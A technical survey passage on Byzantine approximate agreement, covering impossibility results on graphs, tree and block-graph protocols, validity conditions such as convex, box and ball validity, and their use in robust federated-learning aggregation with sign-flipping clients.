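The obstacle is not specific to the safe-area method. *Wait-free approximate agreement on graphs* (2021) gives a direct proof that approximate agreement is impossible on rings of four or more vertices in asynchronous systems where all parties but one may crash. The reason is visible with three parties that communicate through shared memory:

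- A party that hears from nobody may be the only one left, so it must output its own input.
- If two parties hear only from each other, their outputs depend on the order in which they act. Changing that order one step at a time changes one output at a time, so the possible outputs form a walk through the graph from one input to the other. If the inputs are neighbours, the walk must stay on the edge between them.
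- If all three parties take part, the walks between their inputs form a closed loop. The outputs in the remaining runs have to fill in this loop with cliques.

For inputs 1 and 3, the walk must go through 2 or 4. If it goes through 2, a third party with input 4 completes a loop around the whole ring. This loop cannot be filled, because no three vertices of the ring are all neighbours of one another. If the walk goes through 4, a third party with input 2 causes the same problem.

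Rybicki and Verbitsky (2026), in *Solvability of Approximate Agreement on Graphs and Simplicial Complexes*, determined which graphs allow asynchronous approximate agreement under monophonic convexity when parties can only crash. They turn the graph into a shape by filling in every clique of three vertices as a triangle, every clique of four as a solid tetrahedron, and so on. A protocol that tolerates t crashes exists exactly when the shape is (t−1)-connected, meaning that it has no holes of dimension t − 1 or lower:

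- For t = 1, the shape only has to be in one piece, so every connected graph qualifies, including the ring.
- For t = 2, it must also be possible to shrink every loop to a point, which rules out the ring.
- For t = 3, the shape must also not enclose a hollow. The octahedron graph, whose eight triangles form a closed surface, allows agreement with two crashes but not with three.

The impossibility also holds in message-passing networks with t < n/2. It extends to Byzantine parties because they can behave like crashed ones. Chordal graphs have no holes, so this obstacle does not arise for them.

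No algorithm can decide, for every graph, whether a protocol exists for a given t ≥ 2. Geodesic convexity is strictly harder. One of Rybicki and Verbitsky's examples has no holes, but the geodesic hull of three of its vertices is a four-vertex ring. Allowing outputs to be farther apart doesn't always help. In *Meeting in a Convex World*, Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues construct graphs on which no deterministic asynchronous protocol can keep outputs within a distance proportional to the size of the graph, even if at most two parties crash.

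Synchronous parties can avoid the problem by reaching exact agreement, but this can take many rounds. Rybicki and Verbitsky prove that if a graph does not allow asynchronous agreement with t crashes, a synchronous protocol on that graph that tolerates f > t crashes needs at least f/t rounds, provided f + t < n. On the four-vertex ring, tolerating 100 crashes therefore takes at least 50 rounds, although no two vertices are more than two steps apart.

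### Trees and block graphs

Fuchs, Ghinea and colleagues avoid safe areas on trees by running a one-dimensional protocol twice (*Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs*, 2025). Suppose the root r has neighbours u and v, and u also has neighbours x and y. The honest inputs are x and v, whose hull is {x, u, r, v}.

1. Each party walks around the whole tree from the root and lists every vertex each time it reaches it, which gives r, u, x, u, y, u, r, v, r. Here x is at position 3 and v is at position 8.
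2. The parties run approximate agreement on these positions with ε = 1 and round the results. Suppose all honest parties obtain position 5, which is y. This vertex lies outside the honest hull.
3. Each party takes the path from the root to the vertex it found, here r–u–y. Such a path always meets the honest hull, because it passes through the vertex where the branches leading to the honest inputs join.
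4. Each party replaces its input with the nearest vertex on the path, so x becomes u and v becomes r. Both are in the honest hull.
5. The parties run approximate agreement again, this time on positions along the path, and output the resulting vertices.

In step 2, honest parties may find neighbouring vertices instead of the same one, so one party's path may be one edge longer than another's. A party whose final position lies beyond the end of its own path outputs the last vertex of that path.

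The line protocol is Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch's, which ignores liars after detecting them. With a refined path search, the number of rounds is of order log D / log log D, where D is the greatest distance in the tree. Fuchs and colleagues prove that no deterministic protocol can improve on this order when t is a fixed fraction of n. The only local computation in each round is the trimming and averaging used on the line.

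They extend the method to block graphs, which consist of cliques joined at single vertices. Without signatures, t < n/3 is enough for approximate agreement, whatever the clique size, and the same threshold holds in asynchronous networks. With 100 parties and a largest clique of 20 vertices, approximate agreement tolerates 33 Byzantine parties, while exact agreement tolerates only 4. For most other graphs, it is open whether the two problems have different thresholds.

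### Agreement with less communication

If every party broadcasts an input of L bits, each of the n parties receives n inputs, so the total communication is at least of order n²L bits. The minimum possible is of order nL, because every party has to learn the output. Protocols for ordinary Byzantine agreement reach this minimum for long inputs by compressing the values, for example into short hashes. This does not work directly for convex validity, because hashes do not preserve the relative positions of the values.

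Dufay and colleagues instead reduce the number of participants, which is also how their synchronous protocol keeps its safe-area computations small:

1. At the start, there are n groups of parties, which they call supernodes. A good supernode has enough honest members to act as a single honest participant and holds a value in the hull of the honest inputs.
2. In each iteration, the parties form a smaller number of new supernodes. A committee of old supernodes chooses the value of each new one by computing a safe area from its members' values.
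3. When only a few supernodes remain, they broadcast their values, and the parties compute a final safe area.

The assignment of parties to supernodes and supernodes to committees must work whichever parties are Byzantine. A random assignment made in advance would not be enough, because the adversary may choose whom to corrupt after seeing it. Dufay and colleagues use extractors, which are fixed graphs that spread any set of t parties almost as evenly as a random assignment would. Most supernodes and committees therefore have few enough Byzantine members. The extra ε in their resilience bounds, such as t < n/(d+1+ε), allows for the exceptions.

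In finite spaces, where every value fits in L bits, the protocols send on the order of nL·log n bits in total for long inputs. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 parties with inputs of 10 million bits send about 10¹¹ bits, compared with 10¹³ for broadcasting all the inputs. In d-dimensional space, a safe point may need more digits than the inputs, for example when it is where two diagonals cross. Total communication there is n^(1+o(1))·L bits, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The protocols take on the order of n rounds.

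The parties can also settle several questions in one run if each party combines its inputs into one long value. The number of liars they can tolerate depends on the largest Helly number among the questions, not on the number of questions, just as boxes have the same Helly number in every dimension.

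## High dimension and weaker validity conditions

With 100 parties, the bound t < n/(d+1) allows 33 Byzantine parties in two dimensions, 24 in three and 9 in ten. It allows only one at d = 98, and none from d = 99 onwards.

In low dimensions, many arrangements of points have a non-empty safe area even when n narrowly misses the bound. When d is at least n − 1, however, almost all inputs place the n points at the corners of a simplex, which makes the safe area for t = 1 empty even if no party tries to make it empty.

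This matters most in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, every client estimates a gradient from a random batch of its data. The gradient is a vector with one coordinate per model parameter, which describes how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. A server combines the gradients into one vector and uses it to adjust the model. Without a server, the clients send their gradients to each other and run approximate agreement to keep their copies of the model similar. Under convex validity, even a small model with 10,000 parameters would need at least 10,002 clients to tolerate one liar.

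### The case against convex validity, and a reply

Cambus and colleagues also object that convex validity excludes rules people already use to combine gradients. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the n − t points whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. Another rule picks the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to the others. Like the geometric median, both can fall outside the honest hull, because a liar may place its point among the honest ones and enter the average or become the medoid.

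In high dimensions, convex validity can force the output far from almost all honest inputs. Suppose there are 102 parties in 100 dimensions and t = 1. One honest party and the faulty party both report the origin. The other 100 honest parties have inputs close to a distant point v, each shifted slightly along a different axis. The origin and these 100 points form a simplex, so each point in it is a weighted average of the vertices in only one way. Since any of the 100 inputs might be the faulty one, a safe output can't give weight to any of them, which leaves only the origin. If all 100 inputs were exactly v, then v would be safe too.

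Weaker conditions, however, do not guarantee that the output satisfies every convex constraint that all honest inputs satisfy. If half of the honest inputs are at (0, 0) and half at (0, 1), every point in their convex hull has a first coordinate of 0. Cambus and colleagues point out, in comparing the conditions, that the smallest ball around these inputs also contains (1/2, 1/2). If the first coordinate is a parameter that all honest clients want to leave unchanged, a rule that accepts any point in the ball may change it.

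Losing convex validity may matter little for gradients, because they are estimates from random batches and a small deviation from their hull adds to the error they already have.

### A margin around the hull

Xiang and Vaidya tried to lower the bound by allowing the output to lie up to a distance δ outside the honest hull. With δ = 0.3, three parties at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1 could agree on its centre, which is within 0.29 of every side. In a triangle ten times as large, the centre is 2.9 from each side, so a fixed δ stops helping once the inputs are far enough apart.

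The output may miss the honest hull by up to δ in each coordinate. The proof for t = 1 uses d + 1 parties. One has its input at the origin, and each of the others has its input at distance x > 2dδ along its own axis.

- If the party on the i-th axis is lying, every honest input has an i-th coordinate of 0, so the output's i-th coordinate is at most δ. Since any of these parties may be lying, this applies to every coordinate.
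- If the party at the origin is lying, the coordinates of each honest input sum to x. Every point in the honest hull then has some coordinate of at least x/d, and the output has one of at least x/d − δ, which is greater than δ.

No output satisfies both conditions, so for exact agreement in synchronous networks, the bound remains n > max(3, d+1)·t for any fixed δ. Approximate agreement fails for the same reason, because δ is negligible in a large enough simplex and each party still has to output a point close to its own corner. In asynchronous networks, the bound remains n > (d+2)t.

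A margin that grows with the distances between the honest inputs does help. In Xiang and Vaidya's algorithm, the parties share their inputs by Byzantine broadcast and find the smallest δ for which the convex hulls of all groups of n − t inputs have a common point after each hull is extended by δ. They then use a fixed rule to choose such a point as the output. If t = 1 and the inputs form a simplex, this δ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the simplex. The faulty party cannot make δ arbitrarily large, because one face of the simplex has only honest corners, and the simplex's inscribed ball is smaller than that face's.

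Let D be the largest distance between two honest inputs. For t = 1 and 4 ≤ n ≤ d + 1, the output is less than D/(n − 2) from the honest hull. With 100 parties and one liar, that is about 1% of D, even with a million coordinates. For t ≥ 2, the results cover fewer cases. When n = (d + 1)t, one party fewer than convex validity requires, that distance is less than D/(d − 1). For smaller n, Xiang and Vaidya only conjecture a bound. When n ≤ 3t, no algorithm can guarantee a bound proportional to D.

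### Checking a few coordinates at a time

Xiang and Vaidya also consider a condition requiring that, for every choice of k coordinates, the output projected onto those coordinates lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs projected the same way. Setting k = d gives convex validity, and k = 1 gives box validity.

Without signatures, box validity (k = 1) requires n > 3t in every dimension. If d ≥ 3, k = 2 already requires as many parties as convex validity, which is n > (d+1)t in synchronous networks and n > (d+2)t in asynchronous ones.

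Four parties in three dimensions with t = 1 illustrate the jump. The inputs below are a numerical case of Xiang and Vaidya's construction.

| Party | Input | What the output must satisfy if this party is lying |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 1) | first coordinate ≤ 0 |
| B | (0, 2, 1) | second coordinate ≤ first |
| C | (0, 0, 2) | third coordinate ≤ second |
| D | (−2, −2, −2) | third coordinate ≥ 1 |

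In each row, the other three inputs satisfy the condition. Since nobody knows who is lying, the output must satisfy all four conditions, but the first three force the third coordinate to be at most 0. Each condition involves at most two coordinates, so k = 2 is enough to enforce them.

Box validity does not protect comparisons between coordinates. The coordinate method outputs (0, 1/2, 1), which satisfies the conditions for A and D but violates those for B and C. The rule "option c has more weight than option a" from the voting example also compares two coordinates. Making k large enough to protect this rule already requires as many parties as full convex validity.

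Box validity allows 33 dishonest parties among 100 in any dimension, but the box can extend far beyond the honest inputs. If r is the radius of the honest inputs' minimum enclosing ball, Cambus and colleagues show that a point in the box is at most r√d from the ball's centre. With h honest parties, the distance is also at most r√h. In each coordinate, the point is no farther from the centre than some honest input is, so its squared distance from the centre is at most the sum of the honest inputs' squared distances, which is at most hr². With a million coordinates and 90 honest parties, the limit is about 9.5r rather than 1,000r.

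### Ball validity

Ball validity requires every honest output to lie in the minimum enclosing ball of the honest inputs, a condition that does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Cambus and colleagues introduced it for federated learning in May 2026, along with a relaxed form that enlarges the ball's radius by a constant factor c. The ball contains the convex hull of the honest inputs, so any method that guarantees convex validity also guarantees ball validity.

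The exact form hardly reduces the number of parties required. Cambus and colleagues state that no algorithm achieves it for n ≤ (d+1)t − d when t ≥ d − 1, while n > (d+1)t is enough. In three dimensions with t = 10, it is therefore impossible with 37 or fewer parties and possible with 41 or more.

The simplex that rules out convex validity does not work here, because the minimum enclosing balls of its faces have a common point. The proof instead constructs d + 1 balls that have no common point, although any d of them do. In the plane, two equal discs touch at a point P, and a third, enormous disc touches both of them without reaching P. In d dimensions, d equal balls share only the point P, and the enormous ball passes through the points where any d − 1 of them meet farther out. The proof places inputs at all these meeting points, plus one extra input on the far side of each ball, so that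 each ball is the minimum enclosing ball of n − t inputs. The agreed output would have to lie in all d + 1 balls, which is impossible because they have no common point.

The preprint places t − 1 inputs at each meeting point but counts t − 2, and its total is one short of the number in the theorem. Each group of n − t inputs must also leave out the extra inputs of the other d balls, so each meeting point has room for only t − d inputs. The construction then gives n = (d+1)(t − d + 1), which is 32 instead of 37 in the example.

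Under the corrected count, exact ball validity still cannot reach t < n/3 in high dimensions. For d = 9 and t = 18, the corrected formula gives n = 100, so exact ball validity fails with 18 liars among 100 parties. It also fails in any space with more than nine dimensions, because the inputs may all lie in a nine-dimensional subspace.

The relaxed form works with a server whenever n > 2t. In Cambus and colleagues' MinMax-MEB rule, the server computes the minimum enclosing ball of every group of n − t inputs. It measures how far a point lies outside each ball as a fraction of that ball's radius, and outputs the point whose largest fraction is smallest. If all the inputs in some group coincide, it outputs their common point.

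Since n > 2t, any two groups share a client, so any two balls meet. The worst case that Cambus and colleagues consider is a set of k + 1 equal balls, each touching all the others, where k ≤ d. Their centres are the corners of a regular simplex, and the best output is the simplex's centre, which is √(2k/(k+1)) radii from each corner. This factor is about 1.15 in the plane and 1.22 in three dimensions, and it stays below √2 ≈ 1.41 in all dimensions. Cambus and colleagues show that it is the best possible in the plane and expect a smaller one to be achievable in higher dimensions.

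They also prove factors for the common aggregation rules. The table evaluates them for 100 clients.

| Rule | Proven factor | t = 10 | t = 33 | t = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax-MEB | below √2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| MDA | 1 + 2t/(n−t) | 1.22 | 1.99 | 2.92 |
| Geometric median | 2(n−t)/(n−2t) | 2.25 | 3.94 | 51 |
| Medoid | (3n−2t)/(n−2t) | 3.5 | 6.88 | 101 |

These are upper limits, and Cambus and colleagues do not know whether those for the last three rules are tight. They show by examples that the medoid cannot guarantee a factor of 2 or less and that the geometric median cannot guarantee 1.08. MinMax-MEB computes a ball for every group, so it requires a lot of computation when t is large.

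A factor c also limits the output's distance from the honest average and the honest hull. The average lies in the honest ball, so the output is at most (c+1)r from the average. The ball's centre lies in the hull, so the output is at most cr from the hull. The factor also gives a weaker limit on the output's length. Suppose every honest client scales its gradient down to length 1 or less, and the honest ball's centre is at distance s from the origin. Then s² + r² ≤ 1, by the argument used for BallMidpoint, so the output's length is at most s + cr ≤ √(1 + c²). For c = √2, this bound is about 1.73, while convex validity would keep the length at 1 or less.

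### Enlarging balls until they meet

Without a server, clients have to bring their vectors together over several iterations. In September 2026, Milentijević and Schmid published a method that does this for any n > 3t in any dimension. It uses a new version of Helly's theorem for balls. If every set of at most β balls in a finite family shares a point, for some β ≥ 2, then multiplying all the radii by √(β/(β−1)) gives the whole family a common point. Helly's theorem requires every d + 1 balls to share a point, while this version works for any such β in any dimension but requires larger balls.

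The factor comes from the case where m equal balls are centred at the corners of a regular simplex and are just large enough for every β of them to meet. For all m to meet, the radii must grow by a factor of √(β(m−1)/((β−1)m)). As m grows, this approaches √(β/(β−1)), so no smaller factor works in every dimension.

The proof is easiest to follow when all the balls have the same radius R.

1. Let λ be the smallest factor at which the enlarged balls have a common point x, and suppose λ > 1. Some of the enlarged balls have x on their surface, so their centres are exactly λR from x.
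2. The directions from x to these centres must balance, which means that some weighted average of them is zero. Otherwise, one could move x slightly closer to all of these centres at once, and a smaller λ would be enough.
3. Choose β of these directions at random, independently and with repetition, using the weights from step 2 as probabilities. The directions are unit vectors that average to zero, so the expected squared length of the mean of the β chosen ones is 1/β. Some choice must therefore have a mean with squared length at most 1/β.
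4. The chosen balls number at most β, so before the enlargement they share a point y, which is within R of each of their centres. The average squared distance from y to these centres is thus at most R². It is also at least the average squared distance from the centres to their own mean, which is at least λ²R²(1 − 1/β).

Combining the two limits in step 4 gives λ² ≤ β/(β−1). For balls with different radii, the proof gives smaller balls more weight in step 4.

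We can apply the theorem to groups that each leave out at most t of the n parties. Any β groups together leave out at most βt parties, so they share a party if βt < n. The largest such β is ⌊(n−1)/t⌋. When n > 3t, this is at least 3, so a factor of √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 is enough. With 100 parties and t = 10, β is 9 and the factor is only 1.06. If β = 2, as in the worst case with a server and n > 2t, the theorem gives √2, the same limit that Cambus and colleagues derived from touching balls.

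In each iteration, every party sends its point by consistent broadcast and computes the enlarged minimum enclosing ball of every group of at least n − t points it holds. It then moves to the centre of the minimum enclosing ball of the region where these enlarged balls overlap. Because the honest parties' points together form one of the groups, this region lies within the current honest ball enlarged by a factor of λ, and the contraction proof for BallMidpoint applies with λP in place of P. Each iteration multiplies the radius by at most λ/√2, which is √3/2 ≈ 0.866 in the worst case and 0.75 for 100 parties with t = 10.

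Contraction alone does not ensure validity, because the honest ball may drift a little in each iteration. Adding up these movements gives a weak bound. Milentijević and Schmid show that a larger movement comes with a smaller new radius. Let C be the centre of the current honest ball, P its radius, and q a point common to all the parties' regions. All new honest points lie in a ball around the midpoint between C and q, with squared radius λ²P²/2 − |C − q|²/4. It follows that if the old and new honest balls are both enlarged by a factor of √(2β/(β−2)), the new one lies inside the old one. By induction, every honest output lies in the original honest ball enlarged by that factor. The factor is √6 ≈ 2.45 for β = 3 and about 1.60 for β = 9.

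Part of this loss comes from the iteration. In a synchronous network, the parties could instead share their inputs by Byzantine broadcast and all output the same point in the intersection of the enlarged balls. This point would be within √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 radii of the honest centre, but a deterministic broadcast takes at least t + 1 rounds.

In asynchronous networks, the parties use the gather protocol and need n > 4t. The honest radius shrinks by a factor of √15/4 ≈ 0.968 per iteration, and the outputs stay within 2√10 ≈ 6.32 radii. The guarantee is weaker because a party may not have received all the honest points, so it can compare its region only with the ball of those it received.

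Milentijević and Schmid also calculate limits for MDA as an iterative method. The table compares the methods for 100 parties and at least 99 dimensions, where convex validity tolerates no liars.

| Method | Network | Liars tolerated | Factor per iteration | Iterations for a 1,000-fold reduction | Distance from honest centre, in radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged balls | synchronous | 33 | 0.866 | 49 | 2.45 |
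| MDA | synchronous | 24 | 0.667 | 18 | 7 |
| Enlarged balls | asynchronous | 24 | 0.968 | 215 | 6.32 |
| MDA | asynchronous | 14 | 0.8 | 31 | 11 |

The enlarged balls tolerate more liars and keep the outputs closer, but MDA needs far fewer iterations. The figures of 7 and 11 radii come from adding up the movement in every iteration, so they may overstate how far MDA drifts.

For n > (d+1)t, Milentijević and Schmid's version without enlargement keeps outputs within √2 radii. BallMidpoint is as fast and also guarantees convex validity, so the enlarged version is the more useful result. It is open whether the enlarged version needs the groups of more than n − t points to keep the region inside the enlarged honest ball.

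### Staying close to the honest average

Federated learning usually aims for the average of the honest gradients, also called the centroid. No rule can always find it, because any group of n − t inputs might be the honest one. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* therefore compares algorithms with the best possible guess, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing the averages of all groups of n − t inputs. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the distance from its output to the honest average, divided by the radius of that ball.

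Under convex validity, this ratio can be as large as 2d. The worst case generalises the example with 102 parties. It has n = (d+1)t + 1 parties, with one honest party and t liars at the origin and dt honest parties close to v. For d = 3, t = 1 and v = (4, 0, 0), the honest average is about (3, 0, 0). The candidate averages lie between (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0), so the best guess is off by 0.5. The only safe point is the origin, which is off by 3, or 2d = 6 times as much.

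The following table gives the results for synchronous networks.

| Validity condition | Method | Ratio | Ratio for d = 98 | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | best guess, then safe area | 1 | 1 | t < min(n/3, n/(d+1)) |
| Strong | MDA | at most 4 | at most 4 | t < n/4 |
| Box | box algorithm | at most 2√d | at most 19.8 | t < n/3 |
| Convex | any safe-area method | at least 2d | at least 196 | t < min(n/3, n/(d+1)) |

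For MDA, the preprint's theorem gives a ratio of 4, while its summary table gives 3.8. No algorithm that satisfies strong validity can guarantee a ratio below 2.

A ratio of 1 is not enough by itself. To reach it, each party replaces its input with the best guess and then runs a safe-area algorithm. Suppose that 90 honest parties all hold the same point and ten liars hold another. The candidate averages reach up to a ninth of the way towards the liars' point, so the best guess lies an eighteenth of the way. By choosing a distant enough point, the liars can move the output as far as they like, even though the honest parties all started in agreement.

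The box algorithm avoids this with a polynomial-time computation. In each iteration, a party trims each coordinate as in one dimension, which gives one box. It also computes the smallest box around the candidate averages, which requires only the averages of the n − t lowest and n − t highest values in each coordinate. The two boxes always overlap, and the party moves to the middle of the overlap.

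*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to the geometric median of the honest inputs. When d > 3, safe-area methods have an unbounded ratio in the example with v, because the geometric median of every group is at v while the safe point is at the origin. A box algorithm again achieves 2√d. If MDA uses the geometric median instead of the average, the parties may never converge. Half of the honest parties can start at one point and half at another, and in every round the liars can support each half's position so that neither moves.

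When the faulty nodes send nothing, there is only one candidate, so the best guess is exact and any other output has an infinite ratio, however small its error. This is why the ratio is unbounded for Krum, a widely used rule that selects one received gradient with a small total distance to its nearest neighbours.

### Experiments

Cambus and colleagues tested these rules by training image classifiers with ten clients, one or two of them Byzantine. The Byzantine clients computed their gradients correctly and then reversed the sign, which pushes the model in the wrong direction without making the gradient unusually long. The researchers trained a small three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and a convolutional network to sort colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR10). They trained on 37,800 of the 42,000 digit images and 50,000 of the 60,000 photographs, and tested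 on the rest.

They divided the data among the clients in three ways. In the uniform split, all clients had similar data. In the mild split, a client's share of a class could be 5%, 10% or 15%. In the extreme split, each client had images from at most two classes, so honest gradients could differ widely. They trained both with a server and without one. Without a server, the clients exchanged vectors for about log r agreement rounds in learning round r.

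They report that the box algorithm with geometric medians reached more than 78% accuracy in all settings with one Byzantine client, and that methods based on geometric medians withstood the reversed gradients better than those based on averages.

The experiments could not include a safe-area method, because with ten clients, one of them a liar, convex validity is possible only up to d = 8, and even the small network has far more parameters than that. They therefore show that training can work without convex validity, but not how much accuracy is lost under the weaker conditions. Reversing the sign is also a simple attack, because the liars do not adapt their vectors to the rule that the others use. The ratios apply to a single aggregation step, while accuracy results from many learning rounds, and Cambus and colleagues caution that the two are hard to link.
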